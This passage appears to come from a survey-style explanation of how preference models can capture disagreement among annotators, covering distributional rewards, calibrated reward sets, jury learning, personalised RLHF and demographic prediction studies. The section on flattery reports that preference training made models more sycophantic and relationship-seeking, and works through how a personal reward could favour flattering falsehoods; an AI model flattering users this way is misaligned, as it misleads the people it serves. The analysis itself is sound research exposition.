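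Some of the spread may come from careless work. Huang and colleagues estimated the reliability of MultiPref's annotators and found an average of 0.646, with most between 0.5 and 0.8. However, annotators who consistently disagree with the others may also receive low scores. A predicted spread combines carelessness, ambiguity and real differences in values, so it can't separate carelessness from dissent either.

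### AI judges pick winners too

Developers often use language models as judges to compare other models' answers. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner about as often when people disagreed about which answer was better as when they agreed. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs people disagreed on and 73.1% of those they agreed on. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%, respectively.

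When one answer in a divided pair complied and the other refused, the judge preferred the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. In a separate test on ambiguous requests, answers that covered several interpretations scored 8.5 out of 10 on average, while those that asked the user for clarification scored 6.9. Training a policy to ask for clarification may therefore lower its benchmark scores, even if many users would appreciate being asked.

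Zhang and colleagues used their classification model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. Of the 50 prompts the model ranked as most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and 8 were ambiguous. The benchmark's AI judge preferred the complying answer in all 21 cases. Six of the ambiguous prompts had an answer that asked for clarification, and five of those answers lost. The model may therefore find extreme cases better than its AUROC suggests, although the researchers don't report how common these two kinds of prompt are in the rest of the benchmark.

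One recommendation is to remove divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would stop the benchmarks from penalising reasonable policies, but it would also leave out the cases where a model's handling of disagreement matters most. A developer could keep those prompts in a separate test that accepts more than one kind of answer.

### Avoiding answers that divide people

A developer can make a policy cautious by rewarding it for a low quantile of the predicted scores instead of the mean. The 0.01 quantile is the score that only 1% of the distribution falls below. In the mean-and-variance version, this quantile is μ − 2.33σ, so an answer with a large spread needs a much higher mean to earn the same reward as one with a small spread.

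Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, using models trained on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. A jailbroken answer is often both helpful and harmful, so it should have a large spread.

| Model trained on mixed data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, mean score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
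| Mean-and-variance, 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread didn't help by itself, and both distributional models did worse than the standard one when the researchers used only their means. The improvement came from using the low quantile. The researchers tested the models on prepared pairs of answers, and a policy trained with one of these models might find other harmful answers that the model overrates. Fang and colleagues also used their anchored model to choose the best of several answers to each prompt. Another preference model rated the chosen answers higher when they used lower quantiles.

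This caution might favour bland answers. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 for the rest, so the average is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 4.4. A normal distribution with these values has a 0.01 quantile of about −9, although nobody loses more than 1 unit. The model would penalise the answer for a spread that comes mostly from people who benefit a great deal. An accurate categorical model would put the quantile at −1, but the cautious policy would still leave the grant out, because doing so gives 0.

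One reply is that developers should use a low quantile only where the worst outcome is serious. Caution makes more sense for safety than for style, because few users would miss bomb-making instructions but many might miss a good joke. The categorical model was also equally accurate on helpfulness with and without caution, which suggests that its choices between ordinary answers didn't get much worse, though accuracy doesn't measure blandness. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) accept that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues, but add that a system which relies on such responses too much becomes less useful, and that apparently neutral wording can still be biased.

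A policy could also respond to a large predicted spread by asking a question or presenting several views. Asking for clarification makes sense if annotators disagree because the request is ambiguous. If they disagree about whether hitting a pet is acceptable, clarification won't help much, and an answer that explains both positions may be better. The spread alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so the developer needs another way to tell them apart. With so many false alarms, a policy that asked a question whenever the model predicted division would annoy users with unnecessary questions.

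### A set of rewards that matches the vote

To present several views, a policy needs a way to identify them. Halpern and colleagues train a set of preference models, each with a consistent ranking of answers and a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the models that rank A above B equals the share of annotators who prefer A. If 70% of annotators prefer the funeral speech with the joke, models with 70% of the weight should rank that version higher. The method needs soft labels but no annotator identifiers.

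A fairly small set of preference models can approximate the spread of judgements in a population. Suppose we draw k annotators at random and give each one a model that reproduces their choices. If a share p of the population prefers A, the share in the sample has a variance of p(1 − p) / k, which is at most 1 / (4k). With 25 models, the average squared error is therefore at most 0.01, equivalent to missing the true share by about 10 percentage points. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the population. Halpern and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, but also show that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares, so no efficient method exists unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false.

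In practice, the models in the set are trained one at a time, the first on the soft labels and each later one on the remaining error, and then all the weights are adjusted. On four datasets, two to four models matched the votes better than the best possible single deterministic reward, and the gains tapered off at about six.

The comparison doesn't show that a set of models predicts votes better than one model trained on soft labels, because its baseline is a deterministic reward, which assigns all the probability to the majority's favourite. On a vote of 70 to 30, this baseline predicts 100% and has a squared error of 0.09, while a Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels can predict 70% and have no error.

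Its advantage is that the models rank answers differently, so the developer can train a separate policy on each. An application could show the user every policy's answer, combine the answers, let the user choose a policy, or pick one at random according to the weights. With random selection, about 70% of the funeral speeches would include the joke, compared with almost all of them under ordinary RLHF with a weak penalty.

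A well-calibrated set of models might include one with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove such outliers with a limited loss of calibration, although the guarantee is weak unless the set was already very accurate.

The models in the set also don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people, because many populations can produce the same votes. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In another population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Votes on every pair split 50 to 50 in both populations, but B is nobody's first choice in the first and the favourite of a third of the second. A perfectly calibrated set could match either one. If it matched the wrong one, the policies trained on it might never write the answer that a third of users like best. Halpern and colleagues note that votes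 on pairs can't solve this problem, and that developers would have to ask annotators to rank several answers or choose the best of them.

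## Modelling each annotator separately

A set of rewards can match the vote without identifying who holds which view. If the data link each vote to an annotator, a model can instead learn how each person judges and predict that person's verdict on a new example. The developer can then see whose judgement is overruled when the predictions conflict.

### Jury learning

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon et al. (2022) built a classifier of this kind for toxic online comments. In their data, 17,280 annotators rated 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with five annotators per comment. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, annotators disagreed 36% of the time.

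The model works much like a film recommender. It learns a list of numbers for each annotator and for each group that annotators belong to, such as a gender or political affiliation. It combines these with a representation of a comment to predict how a particular annotator would rate that comment.

The operator of the classifier then chooses the composition of a jury, for example six women and six men. The program repeatedly draws juries with this composition from the annotators in the dataset, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of these averages. The program also shows how many of the juries would have decided differently, and the smallest change in composition that would reverse the verdict. Operators can vary the composition by topic, so that more women judge comments about women's issues.

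On new comments, the predictions differed from an annotator's rating by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which predicts the same rating for everyone, was off by 0.90. A version given the annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from individuals' own past ratings. Some of the improvement may reflect differences in how strict annotators are. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding one constant per annotator made predictions far more accurate.

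Sixteen moderators of online communities then composed juries of twelve. On average, their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members in the dataset and changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. The changes were mostly to divisive comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46% of the time on comments whose classification changed and 37% on the rest.

The two classifiers also differ in design, so the 13.6% can't be attributed to the choice of jury alone. Even with the dataset's own mix of annotators, the jury model predicted average ratings better than the standard classifier, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41. Some decisions would therefore probably have changed with an unselected jury too.

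### A vector for each person

An annotator's strictness doesn't help predict comparisons, because someone who scores every answer one point lower still picks the same winner. A preference model instead has to learn which qualities each annotator cares about.

In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Lipton and Liu (2024) learn a vector (a list of numbers) for each annotator, an approach they call personalised RLHF. The model takes the vector as input along with the text, and training adjusts both the vector and the model to fit the annotator's choices. In one version, each annotator's vector is a weighted mixture of a few shared vectors, so annotators with similar tastes can benefit from each other's choices.

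The method can produce a preference model or train a policy directly. For direct training, it minimises

α × (DPO loss with the annotator's own vector) + (1 − α) × (DPO loss with a generic vector),

where α lies between 0 and 1. The generic vector learns from everyone's votes, and the policy uses it for people it knows nothing about. On OpenAI's summarisation data, the personalised models fitted individual annotators' preferences better than ordinary ones did. But a newcomer gets only the generic vector, so the method mainly benefits people who contributed to the training data.

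### Inferring tastes from a few comparisons

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, avoid training a new vector for each newcomer. They train a second network, the encoder, to read a few of a person's comparisons and infer a latent variable z, a list of numbers that summarises the person's tastes. The preference model then scores answers using z. Training maximises

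average log-probability of the person's choices given z − distance of the inferred z from a default distribution,

where the distance is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The penalty keeps the encoder from reading more into a few votes than they support. The encoder returns a range of plausible values for z, so the developer can also see how uncertain it is.

Votes don't determine the scale of a person's rewards, so the rewards can be far larger for one value of z than for another. Poddar and colleagues therefore tried replacing an answer's reward with the average probability that the person prefers it to other answers, which is in effect a Borda count for a single person.

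They tested the method on simulated annotators. In one dataset, two annotators agreed on the best and worst of four kinds of pet but disagreed about the order of the other two. In the others, each annotator judged answers by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows how often models based on GPT-2 predicted the right choice.

| Simulated data | Bradley-Terry | Distributional model | Latent variable |
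|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Pets, only pairs that divide the annotators | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Two annotators, one quality each | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Four annotators, one quality each | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The method beat Bradley-Terry by 5 percentage points on all pet pairs and by 37 points on the divisive ones. It did no better when the simulated annotators all had the same preferences. For the two annotators who judged by different qualities, the researchers had removed the pairs on which the two agreed, so a single reward could hardly beat chance. The experiments show that the encoder can distinguish annotators who differ sharply, but they don't measure how often real annotators differ that much.

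The method also tolerates some inconsistency. It still outperformed the alternatives when the researchers reversed a quarter of the choices given to the encoder. It lost this advantage when they reversed half, because the choices then carried no information.

### Shared features and personal weights

In a simpler design, everyone shares the same description of an answer, and people differ only in how much they value each part of it. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the reward of person h for answer y to prompt x as

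r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y).

Here φ(x, y) is a list of feature scores that are the same for everyone, and w_h is the list of the person's weights. The dot means multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results.

Suppose there are two features, brevity and detail. Ana gives brevity a weight of 1 and detail a weight of 0.5, while Ben's weights are the other way round.

| | Brevity | Detail | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
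|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Long answer | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Ana and Ben both value brevity and detail, and they agree on how brief and how detailed each answer is. But Ana's reward is 1 higher for the short answer, while Ben's is 1 higher for the long one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, Ana picks the short answer 73% of the time and Ben picks it 27% of the time. A single reward function fitted to equal numbers of their votes would give both answers the same reward.

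In practice, training learns the features and the weights together from votes that carry annotator identifiers, and nobody names the features. Different combinations of features and weights can fit the votes equally well. For example, doubling a feature's scores and halving every annotator's weight on it changes no prediction. A learned feature may also mix several qualities, so a developer can't assume that it measures a single one, such as brevity.

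When a new person arrives, the developer keeps the features fixed and estimates only that person's weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which computers solve reliably even with little data.

Barreto and colleagues also derive how well performance in training predicts performance on people in general. With m annotators who each judge n comparisons, the main term of their error bound is proportional to

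√((W / n + B) / m),

where W is the average variation in the model's loss within one person's comparisons and B is the variation between people. As in testing, extra votes from each annotator can't make up for having too few annotators, because they shrink only W / n.

For a fixed number of votes, the bound is lowest when every vote comes from a different person. A developer still shouldn't collect only one vote per person, because the data would then not show how any one person's choices relate to each other. The bound describes how far to trust the training results, not how many votes it takes to learn a person's weights.

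### How many judgements a new person must give

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model had to discover its own features. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new people, it predicted their choices about 70% of the time. Thirty comparisons per person were enough for it to adapt well, and more helped only slightly.

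Other ways of using the ten comparisons failed. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary preference model for each person did no better than leaving the model unchanged, which suggests that features learned from pooled votes don't capture what people disagree about. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro performed at chance with the ten comparisons in their prompts. Both models are now old, and a preference for adverbs is hard to guess, but *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still found that preference models given a person's past comparisons as context fail to capture which answers the person preferred. The paper proposes using those comparisons to update a small set of personal weights before the model scores new answers.

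A developer can also ask fewer questions by choosing them well. If Ana only chooses between short answers and long, detailed ones, her votes show whether she values brevity more than detail, but not how much she values either. Someone with a weight of 2 on both features and someone with a weight of 0 on both would each split their votes evenly. A choice between an answer that is both brief and detailed and one that is neither would distinguish them.

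Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, automate this. They use the same formula as Barreto and colleagues. After each vote, they estimate the person's weights and how uncertain each combination of weights still is, then generate two answers that differ along the most uncertain combination. A new person's weights can be estimated from 10 to 20 votes. In Poddar and colleagues' simulated navigation and robot tasks, a similar way of choosing questions halved the number needed to reach the same performance.

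Shenfeld and colleagues also tested their method on real users, who preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the personal weights were responsible, because a reward pooled from all the users might also have beaten the default.

### When personal rewards help

Barreto and colleagues compare choosing an answer before and after the developer learns who the user is. Let p_h be the probability that person h prefers A to B. A developer who must choose one answer for everyone satisfies at most

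max(average of p_h, 1 − average of p_h)

of the users. If the developer can choose for each person, the share rises to

average of max(p_h, 1 − p_h).

The gain from using personal rewards depends on how much the annotators' preferences differ. In the funeral speech example, both formulas give 70% if everyone leans towards the joke equally, so personal rewards add nothing. If the annotators form two fixed camps, personal rewards raise the share from 70% to 100%.

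In the simulations too, the reward-feature model's lead over the standard preference model was greatest where people disagreed most. When Barreto and colleagues made the simulated people more alike, the standard model became more accurate, while the reward-feature model's accuracy hardly changed as long as it had at least 32 features. They also used existing preference models as stand-ins for people, keeping only the pairs on which at least three models disagreed with the majority. With 50 comparisons from each new stand-in, the reward-feature model matched or beat the standard model in most cases.

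### A test on real people

Simulated annotators disagree as much as researchers program them to, so tests on real people matter more. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran a large one. They invited back 530 participants from the PRISM dataset, living in 52 countries, two years after they had first rated models' answers. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which:

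- a standard Llama model with eight billion parameters
- the same model after DPO training on all PRISM participants' pooled votes
- the same model after personalised DPO training, using the method of Li and colleagues and the participant's own vector
- a Llama model whose prompt described the participant's background, in some cases with a summary of their past preferences

Participants preferred both models trained on PRISM to the other two, but the personal vectors added only a marginal gain over pooled training. Most of the benefit came from learning what PRISM participants liked in general.

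Real gains were much smaller than the simulations had suggested, for several possible reasons. Kirk and colleagues note that pooled training can adapt to people indirectly, because people with different tastes often ask different things. PRISM also has few comparisons per person, its answers may have been too alike to reveal much about people's tastes, and some of those tastes may have changed in two years. The study tested only one method of personalised training, so a method with better questions might do better.

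The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. GPT-4o reproduced the overall ranking of the four models, but it predicted individual judgements far less well than the participants' own consistency would allow. Simulated users may therefore be good enough for comparing models on average but a poor guide to whether a model has learned one person's tastes.

Participants also said they would rather have personalisation based on preferences they state or judgements they give than on tastes inferred from their demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. This gives developers some reason to ask new users a few questions openly, even if they could guess the answers from old conversations.

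### What the predictions leave undecided

Even perfect predictions of everyone's judgements don't determine what a system should do. A platform either removes a comment or leaves it up for everybody, so someone has to decide whose predicted ratings count and how to combine them. A later section compares rules for doing this.

In jury learning, the operator chooses whose judgments count by setting the make-up of the jury. Gordon and colleagues accept that an operator could deliberately leave out a relevant group, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They also warn that a platform could blame its juries for decisions that are really its own. They recommend publishing each jury's make-up so that people affected by its decisions can object to it, and they insist that the platform remains responsible. An operator who uses ordinary majority labels makes the same choice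 implicitly by accepting whichever annotators happened to label the data.

A chatbot developer can often avoid combining users' judgements by giving each user a personal reward. Ana can have short answers and Ben long ones, and neither loses anything. Personal rewards are harder to defend when an answer affects other people. Someone who asks for a funeral speech may love a joke in it, but mourners who find the joke tasteless will have to listen to it, and the speaker's reward doesn't include their preferences. The developer therefore still has to decide which matters each user may settle alone.

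### Flattery

Another objection is that personal rewards teach a model to flatter. If a user rewards answers that agree with their opinions, a personal preference model will learn to score agreement highly. Unlike a pooled model, it can also learn which opinions to agree with.

PRISM-X gives this worry some support. Training on people's preferences made models wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded these traits in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues warn that the traits could be harmful in the long run. Pooled training made models change in the same ways, so abandoning personal rewards wouldn't remove the problem, which lies partly in treating immediate approval as the goal.

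One reply is that developers can set limits outside the personal part of the reward. Li and colleagues suggest that people may share standards such as truthfulness and harmlessness while differing over length or style. Barreto and colleagues say their design makes it easy to add features for agreed standards such as safety and factuality. Such a feature works as a limit only if the developer fixes its weight for everyone. If the model estimated that weight from each user's votes, someone who kept choosing flattering falsehoods would end up with a low or even negative weight on accuracy.

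A fixed weight may not be enough either. Suppose a user's personal reward gives a flattering falsehood 2 points more than an accurate answer, and the shared accuracy feature takes 3 points off the falsehood. The accurate answer wins by 1 point. For a user whose personal weights are twice as large, the falsehood gains 4 points and wins by 1. A developer with a reliable way to check accuracy can prevent this by rejecting inaccurate answers first and using the personal reward only to choose among the rest.

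Such a check would stop a model from confirming a user's false beliefs, but the model could still take the user's side on every question of politics or values without saying anything false. The developer could add a shared rule about balance, but people disagree about what counts as balanced, so the rule would need a judgement that holds for all users.

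## How much background tells about an annotator's judgements

A model can learn a person's tastes only from that person's judgements, and most users never supply any. But developers may know, or could ask for, a user's background, such as age, gender, country or education. Background would be a useful substitute if people who share it judged alike. Most researchers who have tested this had models predict how offensive, toxic or polite a particular person will find a text, and their results seem to conflict. Only a few have tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers.

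### A baseline, a shift and a remainder

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, divide each judgement into three parts:

judgement = item baseline + shift linked to background + personal remainder.

The baseline is the average judgement of a broad population. The shift is how far people with a given background differ from the baseline, on average, on that text. The remainder is the effect of everything else on a person's judgement, from settled tastes to lapses of attention, and it averages zero among people with the same background. Suppose 40% of all annotators call a post offensive, but 50% of those over 60 do. The baseline is 0.4 and the shift for people over 60 is 0.1. Among people over 60, the remainder is 0.5 for those who judge the post offensive (1) and −0.5 for those who don't (0).

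Even a perfect model of background can't predict the remainder. If a model predicts the average judgement of n people, and their remainders are independent with variance σ², its expected squared error is

(error in predicting the baseline and shift) + σ² / n.

Suppose σ² is 0.20, and telling the model about people's background lowers the first term by 0.01, from 0.02 to 0.01.

| People averaged (n) | σ² / n | Error without background | Error with background | Reduction |
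|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.220 | 0.210 | 4.5% |
| 30 | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.017 | 37.5% |

The improvement is the same size in both rows, but the remainder almost hides it for a single person. Wang and colleagues point out that averaging makes the contribution of background easier to see without making background more informative.

The example assumes that the improvement of 0.01 remains after averaging, which would be true if all thirty people had the same background and therefore the same shift. But across a whole population the shifts average to zero, because the baseline is the population's average. Adding the shifts to a model that already includes the baseline would therefore not improve its predictions of that average.

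### Results on three datasets

Wang and colleagues tested these ideas on three datasets. DICES contains chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, POPQUORN contains ratings of Reddit comments, and D3CODE contains judgements of offensiveness from 21 countries. On average, 81 people judged each item in DICES, 9 in POPQUORN and 33 in D3CODE. The researchers reduced every judgement to "offensive" or "not offensive".

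No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in judgements of the same item, a maximum reached in D3CODE. The most any trait explained was 2.6% in POPQUORN and 1.7% in DICES. Two annotators agreed between 63% and 71% of the time, depending on the dataset. Pairs from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups.

An annotator's background trait can explain little of the variation in judgements even when groups differ visibly. If 62% of one group and 38% of an equally large group call a post offensive, group membership explains about 6% of the variation. Guessing each person's judgement from their group's majority would be right 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were ignored.

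The researchers then asked language models to predict individual judgements. Some versions received only the text, some also received the annotator's background, and some had to reason about how that background might affect the judgement before answering. The table gives averages for nine models prompted without further training. Accuracy gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive items, and error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares of people who found an item offensive.

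| | Text only | With background | With background and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for individuals | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.8% |
| Error for groups | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Error for the population | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

Four smaller models that the researchers trained on the task showed a similar pattern. Background slightly lowered their accuracy for individuals, but their population error fell from 0.120 to 0.095, or to 0.075 with reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mixed results of earlier studies may come partly from scoring predictions for individuals.

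The large improvement for the population is puzzling, because shifts cancel out at that level. Part of it may come from how the researchers calculated the predicted shares. A text-only model receives the same input whoever is judging, so unless its output varies at random, it predicts the same "yes" or "no" for everyone, and the predicted share is either 0% or 100%. If 40% of people find a post offensive, even the closer prediction, 0%, has a squared error of 0.16. Adding profiles makes the predictions vary between people, which can bring the predicted share closer to 40% even if the variation has little to do with how each group judges. Shuffling the profiles among annotators would show how much of the improvement depends on matching people to their real backgrounds.

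The models also directly estimated what share of people would find each item offensive. The prompted text-only models' estimates had an error of 0.065, about half the lowest population error in the table. A developer who only wants to know what the population thinks would therefore do better to ask a model for the share than to simulate each annotator.

Adding a profile also lowered the error of the direct estimates, to about 0.05. Wang and colleagues found that text-only models overestimated agreement. For 37% of the items, these models predicted that fewer than 10% of people would object, but this was true of only 17% of items. With profiles, the predicted share fell to about 26%. Profiles apparently lead a model to predict more variation among people, which is useful but doesn't require it to predict accurately how any particular group judges.

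When the models reasoned about background, their predicted shifts matched the groups' general tendencies better than chance. They were much worse at predicting when a group would depart from its usual tendency on a particular text. The best versions beat chance at predicting the direction by less than 4 percentage points.

### The ecological fallacy

Treating a group's average as a fact about each member is called the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, cite earlier research which found that white annotators were more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic. This doesn't mean that any particular white annotator would do so. Suppose 62% of white annotators and 38% of Black annotators call a certain post toxic. A model that predicted each person's label from their race would be wrong about 38% of the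 people in each group, even though the groups do differ on average.

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether background information improves predictions of individual annotators' ratings, using part of the toxicity dataset used in jury learning. Their sample had 5,002 annotators, who rated an average of about 22 comments each. The basic model had a separate output layer for each annotator. Another version added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, testing one trait at a time. A control version had the same extra layers but assigned annotators to groups at random.

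The model with real groups did not significantly improve on either the basic model or the model with random groups. For women's ratings, for example, the basic model scored 62.23 out of 100, the version with real gender groups 62.25 and the version with random groups 62.41. These scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on toxic and non-toxic comments.

This experiment tested whether background adds anything once a model has been trained on a person's own ratings, not how well background predicts the judgements of someone whose ratings the model hasn't seen. In the jury learning study, a model given annotators' groups but not their identities did slightly better than a standard classifier. Background may therefore help a little when nothing else is known about a person, but the classifier was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on combined labels.

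In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to predict individual annotators' ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, and tested it on annotators absent from the training data as well as those in it. They gave the model the text alone, or added the annotator's background (age, gender, race and education), an identifier for the annotator, or both. For annotators in the training data, background helped somewhat and identifiers helped much more. Using both was no better than identifiers alone. For new annotators, background made almost no difference on any of the five tasks.

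To find out why background helped only with familiar annotators, the researchers compared people who had a unique combination of traits with people who had a common one. The gains were largest for people with unique combinations, and small and inconsistent for the rest. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, a model can learn her personal habits through her profile without having to learn anything about Hispanic women in general.

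### Studies in which background helped

Other researchers have found larger benefits. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) built a model from several small subnetworks called experts. For each prediction, the model uses two or three experts, selected according to the text, the annotator's background and a vector learned for that annotator. Different experts can therefore specialise in the judgements of different groups.

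This model predicted ratings of toxic comments more accurately than all the alternatives for every demographic group. It also did best for most groups on offensive comments and doctor-patient conversations. A fine-tuned Llama model did better on the safety of chatbot conversations, where background was least related to people's ratings.

We can't attribute all of these gains to background, because the model also receives a vector for each annotator. Depending on the dataset, between 40% and 92% of annotators appeared in both the training and test data. A version of jury learning had access to the same kinds of information and usually did worse, so the model's design seems to matter too. The method may also be hard to transfer. When Wang and colleagues ran it on their three datasets, its accuracy for individuals was 50.5%, about the same as guessing, though their set-up may not have suited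 it.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) argue in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* that single traits are too coarse. They combined education, political ideology, age, gender, race, sexuality and a few other traits into one representation of each annotator. During training, the model moves two annotators' representations closer together when the annotators give the same text the same label, and further apart when their labels differ. The table shows how well several models predicted individual labels, measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the hateful or toxic labels a model finds with how often its positive predictions are right.

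| Model | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, trained on majority labels | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| Separate output for each annotator, no background | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Combined traits, simple encoding | 0.687 | 0.616 |
| Combined traits, learned representation | 0.725 | 0.645 |

Zhang and Çöltekin used the same toxicity dataset as Orlikowski and colleagues did in 2023. They think the earlier result was negative because a model can't learn a good separate output for each annotator from only about 20 ratings each. This is a reasonable criticism of the 2023 experiment, but it doesn't explain the 2025 result, which came from a model that combined four traits and had no separate outputs.

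The difference might arise because many of the same annotators appear in both the training and test data. Zhang and Çöltekin separated the two sets by text, not by annotator. Their counts imply that all but one of the 2,263 people in the hate-speech test set had also supplied training labels, as had about two-thirds of those in the toxicity test set. With so many traits, a profile will often be unique or nearly so, and the model could use it to identify the annotator. Political ideology is also more like an opinion than a demographic trait, so some of the gain may come from knowing people's views. The results show that a detailed profile can help predict the labels of annotators who are in the training data, but they are weak evidence that it would help with new annotators.

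### Asking a model to judge as a member of a group

A developer without training data from each group might tell a language model to answer as, say, a Black woman. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this on ratings of intimacy, offensiveness and politeness with 23 openly available models. Eleven were base models, trained only to predict text, and twelve were instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow requests. For each text, the researchers compared the ratings that members of the group had given with a model's probabilities for the five possible ratings, both with and without a demographic profile in the prompt.

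Profiles brought ten of the eleven base models closer to the groups' real ratings. Among the instruction-tuned models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse, so the average effect was close to zero.

That average combines opposite effects on different groups. In instruction-tuned models, profiles improved the match with annotators who were white, male, college-educated or had at most a high-school education, but worsened it for Black, Asian and female annotators and those with graduate degrees. The match worsened most for offensiveness, where telling a model to answer as a Black woman lowered its score by 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is equivalent to moving about 35% of the predicted probability one step further from the real ratings. In base models, profiles improved the match on average for every group.

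Occhipinti and colleagues also checked whether the profiles changed the models' ratings by the right amount. The next table shows how much each group's average offensiveness rating differed from the average for all annotators, and how much the group's profile changed the ratings of instruction-tuned models. Ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Group | Actual difference | Change caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
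| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average, but the models overestimated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost the same as everyone else's, yet the models predicted that women would find the comments more offensive. The researchers interpret these predictions as stereotypes.

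Even when a profile improved the match, it didn't necessarily make the model's ratings reflect how the group differed. In the politeness task, models generally rated the emails as less polite than people did, and most profiles raised the models' ratings. This brought them closer to the human ratings, but only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed. Base models' gains on offensiveness probably have a similar explanation, since their ratings started too high and most profiles lowered them.

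These results are less favourable than those of Wang and colleagues, whose prompted models, nearly all instruction-tuned, predicted groups better when given profiles. The measurements may explain some of the difference. Occhipinti and colleagues used each model's full set of probabilities even when there was no profile, so a profile could not improve a model's score just by making its yes-or-no answers vary between people.

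### How far the results can be reconciled

The level of evaluation explains only part of the conflict. Both studies by Orlikowski and colleagues scored predictions for individuals, where the effect of a trait that explains a few per cent of the variation is hard to detect. But the studies with positive results also scored individual predictions.

Combining traits seems to resolve the conflict, but it also makes people easier to identify. The 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues is the best evidence here because it tested combined traits on new annotators, for whom the benefit nearly disappeared. However, it covered only four traits, and all its annotators were from the United States, so it couldn't test whether country matters. Identifiers don't always improve predictions more than background does. Orlikowski and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which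 background improved predictions, while identifiers made them worse than using the text alone.

Background is also likely to matter more when a text concerns the annotator's own group. Earlier research cited by Orlikowski and colleagues found that LGBTQ annotators tended to rate homophobic content as more toxic than other annotators did. A broad collection of rude comments would contain few such cases, so a test that averages over all of them could miss the effect.

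Even within one task, how much background helps can depend on the make-up of the data. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, split a hate-speech dataset in different ways and found that background helped most when annotators mostly agreed on the training texts but disagreed on the test texts. Disagreement in training makes it harder to learn how background relates to labels, but background can explain differences between annotators only if their test labels differ. Plenty of training data and the same demographic groups in both sets also helped.

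Cai and Zafarani therefore designed a model that relies mainly on the text and uses the annotator's background to adjust the prediction when the text leaves it uncertain. The gains came mostly on contested texts and on those where the model had little confidence. If a developer uses background at all, this seems a sensible way to do it, since on most texts a profile adds little and may introduce errors.

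### Comparisons of chatbot answers

Most of this evidence comes from people rating single texts for offensiveness or toxicity, and it may not apply to preference models. An annotator's identifier lets a model learn quickly how strict that person is, which helps it predict their ratings but not which of two responses they will prefer. Many requests to chatbots have nothing to do with anyone's identity.

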